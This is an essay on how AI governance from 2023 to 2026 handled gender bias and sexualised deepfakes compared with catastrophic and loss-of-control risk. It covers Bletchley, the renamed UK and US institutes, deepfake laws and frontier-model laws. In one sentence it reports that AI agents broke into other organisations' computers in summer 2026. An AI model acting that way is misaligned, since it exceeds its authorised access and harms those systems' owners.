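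Swali (2023), in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, found that the summit's programme mentioned "global inequalities" but not gender. She argued that gender matters to catastrophic risks too, because a biological weapon could damage fertility and AI might help somebody design a pathogen that mainly harmed one sex. The second possibility is speculative, but anyone preparing for an engineered disease has to think about pregnant women. On this view, the summit could have discussed gender without changing the subject or spending less time on catastrophic risks.

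The discussions were broader than the programme suggested. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables from the first day. The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, though it could not rule out that future ones would. The group on AI's effects on society was the only one to find an existential threat in existing AI. It concluded that known systems were already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

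Women chaired five of the eight roundtables at the AI Safety Summit, including the one on loss of control, but none of the summaries mentions women or gender. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, does not mention them either. It calls fairness, privacy and reducing bias "critically important", but its plan for further work covers only the most advanced systems.

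Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave the best-known reply at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-designed weapons could endanger humanity and that this demanded global action. She then described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" She asked the same about an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

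Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru had also used "existential" for threats to particular people, but Harris could turn the idea into policy. In the speech in which she announced an American AI Safety Institute, she proposed that "AI safety" should cover everything from threats to individuals to threats to humanity. She did not say what the institute should do if it lacked the resources to study them all.

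Existential risk probably did gain attention and access at Bletchley at the expense of present harms, because the meeting lasted only two days and had 100 seats. The meeting produced no binding rules on either.

### From safety to security

Sunak also set up a British AI Safety Institute and promised it would study all risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also wanted it to consider possible dangers from AI models themselves, not only from people who misuse them.

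Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit when bias was dropped. Of all the changes since 2023, this one fits the critics' account best. But the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which included a new agreement with Anthropic, justified the change on grounds of national security, crime and economic growth. Kyle did not defend it by saying that extinction mattered more than discrimination. Loss of control seems to have been kept because officials could describe it as a security threat.

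The institute may also have given up less work than the new remit implies. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, Sunak's promise about bias never had much influence on its work.

Kyle said his department would continue to deal with bias, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government launched that scheme in 2023 with up to £400,000. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million, 250 times as much. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a serious plan for harms such as bias.

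The new remit leaves room for some harms to women. Kyle created a team to study criminal uses of AI, which could include sexualised deepfakes. The team would have much less reason to study a recruitment program that marks down women's applications, because the employer who buys the program is not usually a criminal. A security agency will tend to notice harms with an obvious offender and miss those caused by an institution's routine work.

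### Paris, Washington and New Delhi

Four days before Kyle's announcement, governments met in Paris for another summit. Its closing statement lists gender equality alongside safety and human rights as a matter for AI governance. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity and did not address harder questions about security.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, objected to the whole subject of AI safety and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. The Journal reports that he referred derisively to Harris's speech. His stance gave those worried about extinction and those worried about deepfakes equal reason to be disappointed.

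American agencies soon followed his lead. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected from outside researchers, and told them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In June 2025 the institute Harris had announced, which NIST housed, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

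Fairness nevertheless lost more government support than safety did. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), an Associated Press story, reports that a congressional committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies about their past efforts to make AI less biased. In July President Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that promote ideas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Michigan Public (2025), Trump's order described these ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI". Harris had used the word "existential" when describing a woman threatened with deepfakes. Brookings adds that the administration's plan told NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks. The plan still directed the renamed centre to test advanced models for threats to national security.

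The administration in Washington wanted faster growth and opposed diversity programmes, and it kept the part of AI safety that it could treat as defence. So safety officials did not take anything away from people working on fairness.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside others such as inclusion, access to computing power and economic development. This was closer to what many AI ethics researchers wanted than Bletchley had been. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the summit, Gebru urged small organisations to pool their computers. Her institute had calculated that a single purchase of $400,000 could replace almost $2 million a year in rented computing. Dozens of countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's non-binding closing declaration.

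Loss of control returned to the American agenda after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in summer 2026, but the standards that companies signed at the White House that September were voluntary. So were the principles from a technology meeting the United States held in late summer for the G20, the group of large economies. Bama Athreya, in *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance* (2026), complains that these principles ignore harm entirely and commit governments to supporting more private investment. Someone who feared extinction could fairly make the same complaint. Warnings of extinction do not seem to have taken over American policy, since Congress had set no strict limits on the most powerful models, which is why lawsuits in autumn 2026 asked judges to impose them.

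### Laws against sexualised deepfakes

One present harm that falls mostly on women has received much more government action. The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of somebody without consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

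The Senate passed the Take It Down Act unanimously, the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, two months before his order against "woke" AI. Its campaigners included his wife, Melania, and Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her and her friends. Unlike a law against biased hiring software, the act gives conservatives a crime to punish and feminists a remedy for abuse, and it costs most AI companies little.

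Britain has gone further. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a specific offence in England and Wales since January 2024, under the Online Safety Act. In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament also made it a crime to create one without consent or ask someone else to. But ministers had not yet brought that offence into force when Grok users began digitally undressing women in photos at the end of 2025.

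Governments reacted to Grok within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it on 10 and 11 January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation into the company on 12 January. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. That day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission began an investigation on 26 January, and a British law making it an offence to create such images took effect on 6 February.

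These measures still leave gaps, and whether they protect a woman depends on where she lives and what the picture shows her wearing. Daisy Dixon found pictures of herself in a bikini or lingerie. The American law covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it would probably not apply to most of them. The British definition also covers people wearing only underwear. The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing fakes that show somebody in sexually explicit activity, and they must write it into national law by 14 June 2027.

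Most of these laws also leave alone the companies that build the tools. They punish people who make or share the pictures, or require platforms to remove them. Minnesota tried to ban "nudification" tools themselves, but Musk's company xAI sued and a federal appeals court blocked the law, according to the report that Athreya cites. Even successful enforcement can fail to address the harm to women. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. The fine was for exposing children to pornography, not for what the site did to the women in the pictures.

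### How the law treats catastrophe

The table compares the main laws against sexualised deepfakes with those that address catastrophic risk.

| Law | Danger | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Deepfakes | January 2024 | Nobody may share them without consent |
| US Take It Down Act | Deepfakes | May 2025 (platforms: May 2026) | Nobody may publish them without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours |
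| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Deepfakes | February 2026 | Nobody may create or request them without consent |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Catastrophe | August 2025 (fines: August 2026) | Developers must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophe | January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
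| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophe | January 2027 | Much the same as in California |

California defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. None of the three laws on catastrophe forbids building a more powerful system. They mainly require a company that trains a dangerous model to write down how it plans to keep the model safe, whereas a man who posts a fake nude picture of a colleague can go to prison.

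This comparison makes the deepfake laws look better than they are in one respect, because most of them apply only after someone has been hurt. A woman usually has to find the picture before she can ask a platform to remove it. Laws against extinction have to work beforehand, since nobody would be left to use them afterwards. Rules about plans and tests are weak, but they do apply before the harm happens.

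Laws on catastrophic risk and laws on deepfake pornography do not seem to have competed much. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on catastrophic risk on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed another that lets victims of deepfake pornography sue companies that knowingly help to produce it.

The EU has handled discrimination differently. The EU AI Act treats AI used in hiring, education and policing as "high-risk" and requires the makers of these systems to check for bias. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027, to reduce the burden on business. The rules for the most powerful models had already taken effect on time. Companies can comply with those by following a code of practice, which names four risks they must always assess, including loss of control but not discrimination.

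### Where gender appears in the rules, and where it binds

Cupać read the main international texts on AI for references to gender and for broader terms, such as fairness, that could cover it. The table shows what she found in six of them.

| Text | Legally binding? | What it includes on gender |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | No | One mention, in a list of inequalities to reduce |
| G20 principles (2019) | No | The same mention, copied from the OECD |
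| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | No | A whole policy area, covering stereotypes, pay and women's part in developing AI |
| G7 Hiroshima documents (2023) | No | Nothing explicit |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Gender equality as a general aim, and gender balance among experts |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify it | A duty to respect gender equality throughout an AI system's life |

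No court can enforce the text that treats gender most fully. Cupać sees progress because recent texts are more explicit about gender than early ones, but she finds that few consider, as *Gender Shades* did, how gender combines with race or class.

She is somewhat generous to the EU AI Act. The Act asks developers of low-risk systems to consider gender equality, but only through voluntary codes. Its general statement about equality is in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty by itself. Women get more protection from the high-risk rules, which contain no bans specific to gender but could expose a biased hiring program, if and when they apply.

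Cupać also warns that rules built around separate risks tend to treat harm as something that happens to individuals, and so overlook patterns. Deepfake laws have succeeded partly because they suit this approach. A woman can show a court the picture and often name the man who posted it. But if a recruitment program lowers every woman's score a little, the women who miss out on jobs because of it may never find out.

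Several writers in autumn 2026 still thought governments were neglecting women. In *AI's Anti-Woman Problem*, Kim (2026) urged policymakers who were finally taking AI safety seriously not to forget bias. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes such bias in hiring, lending and medicine. In South Africa, Janine Deselaers and Janet Heard warned in *Forget future existential threats* (2026) that alarm about rogue agents might distract people from the automation of gendered abuse.

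Their complaint is stronger about bias than about deepfakes, because legislators have acted faster on deepfakes than on almost anything else in AI. But those laws only help if they are enforced, and a woman whose pictures spread to a site in another country may get little help from them.

Athreya wants binding rules and penalties, with women helping to write them, and hopes for more when Britain hosts the G20 in 2027. Britain has made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake. It has also removed bias from its AI institute's remit, and in Paris it declined to sign a statement that mentioned gender equality.
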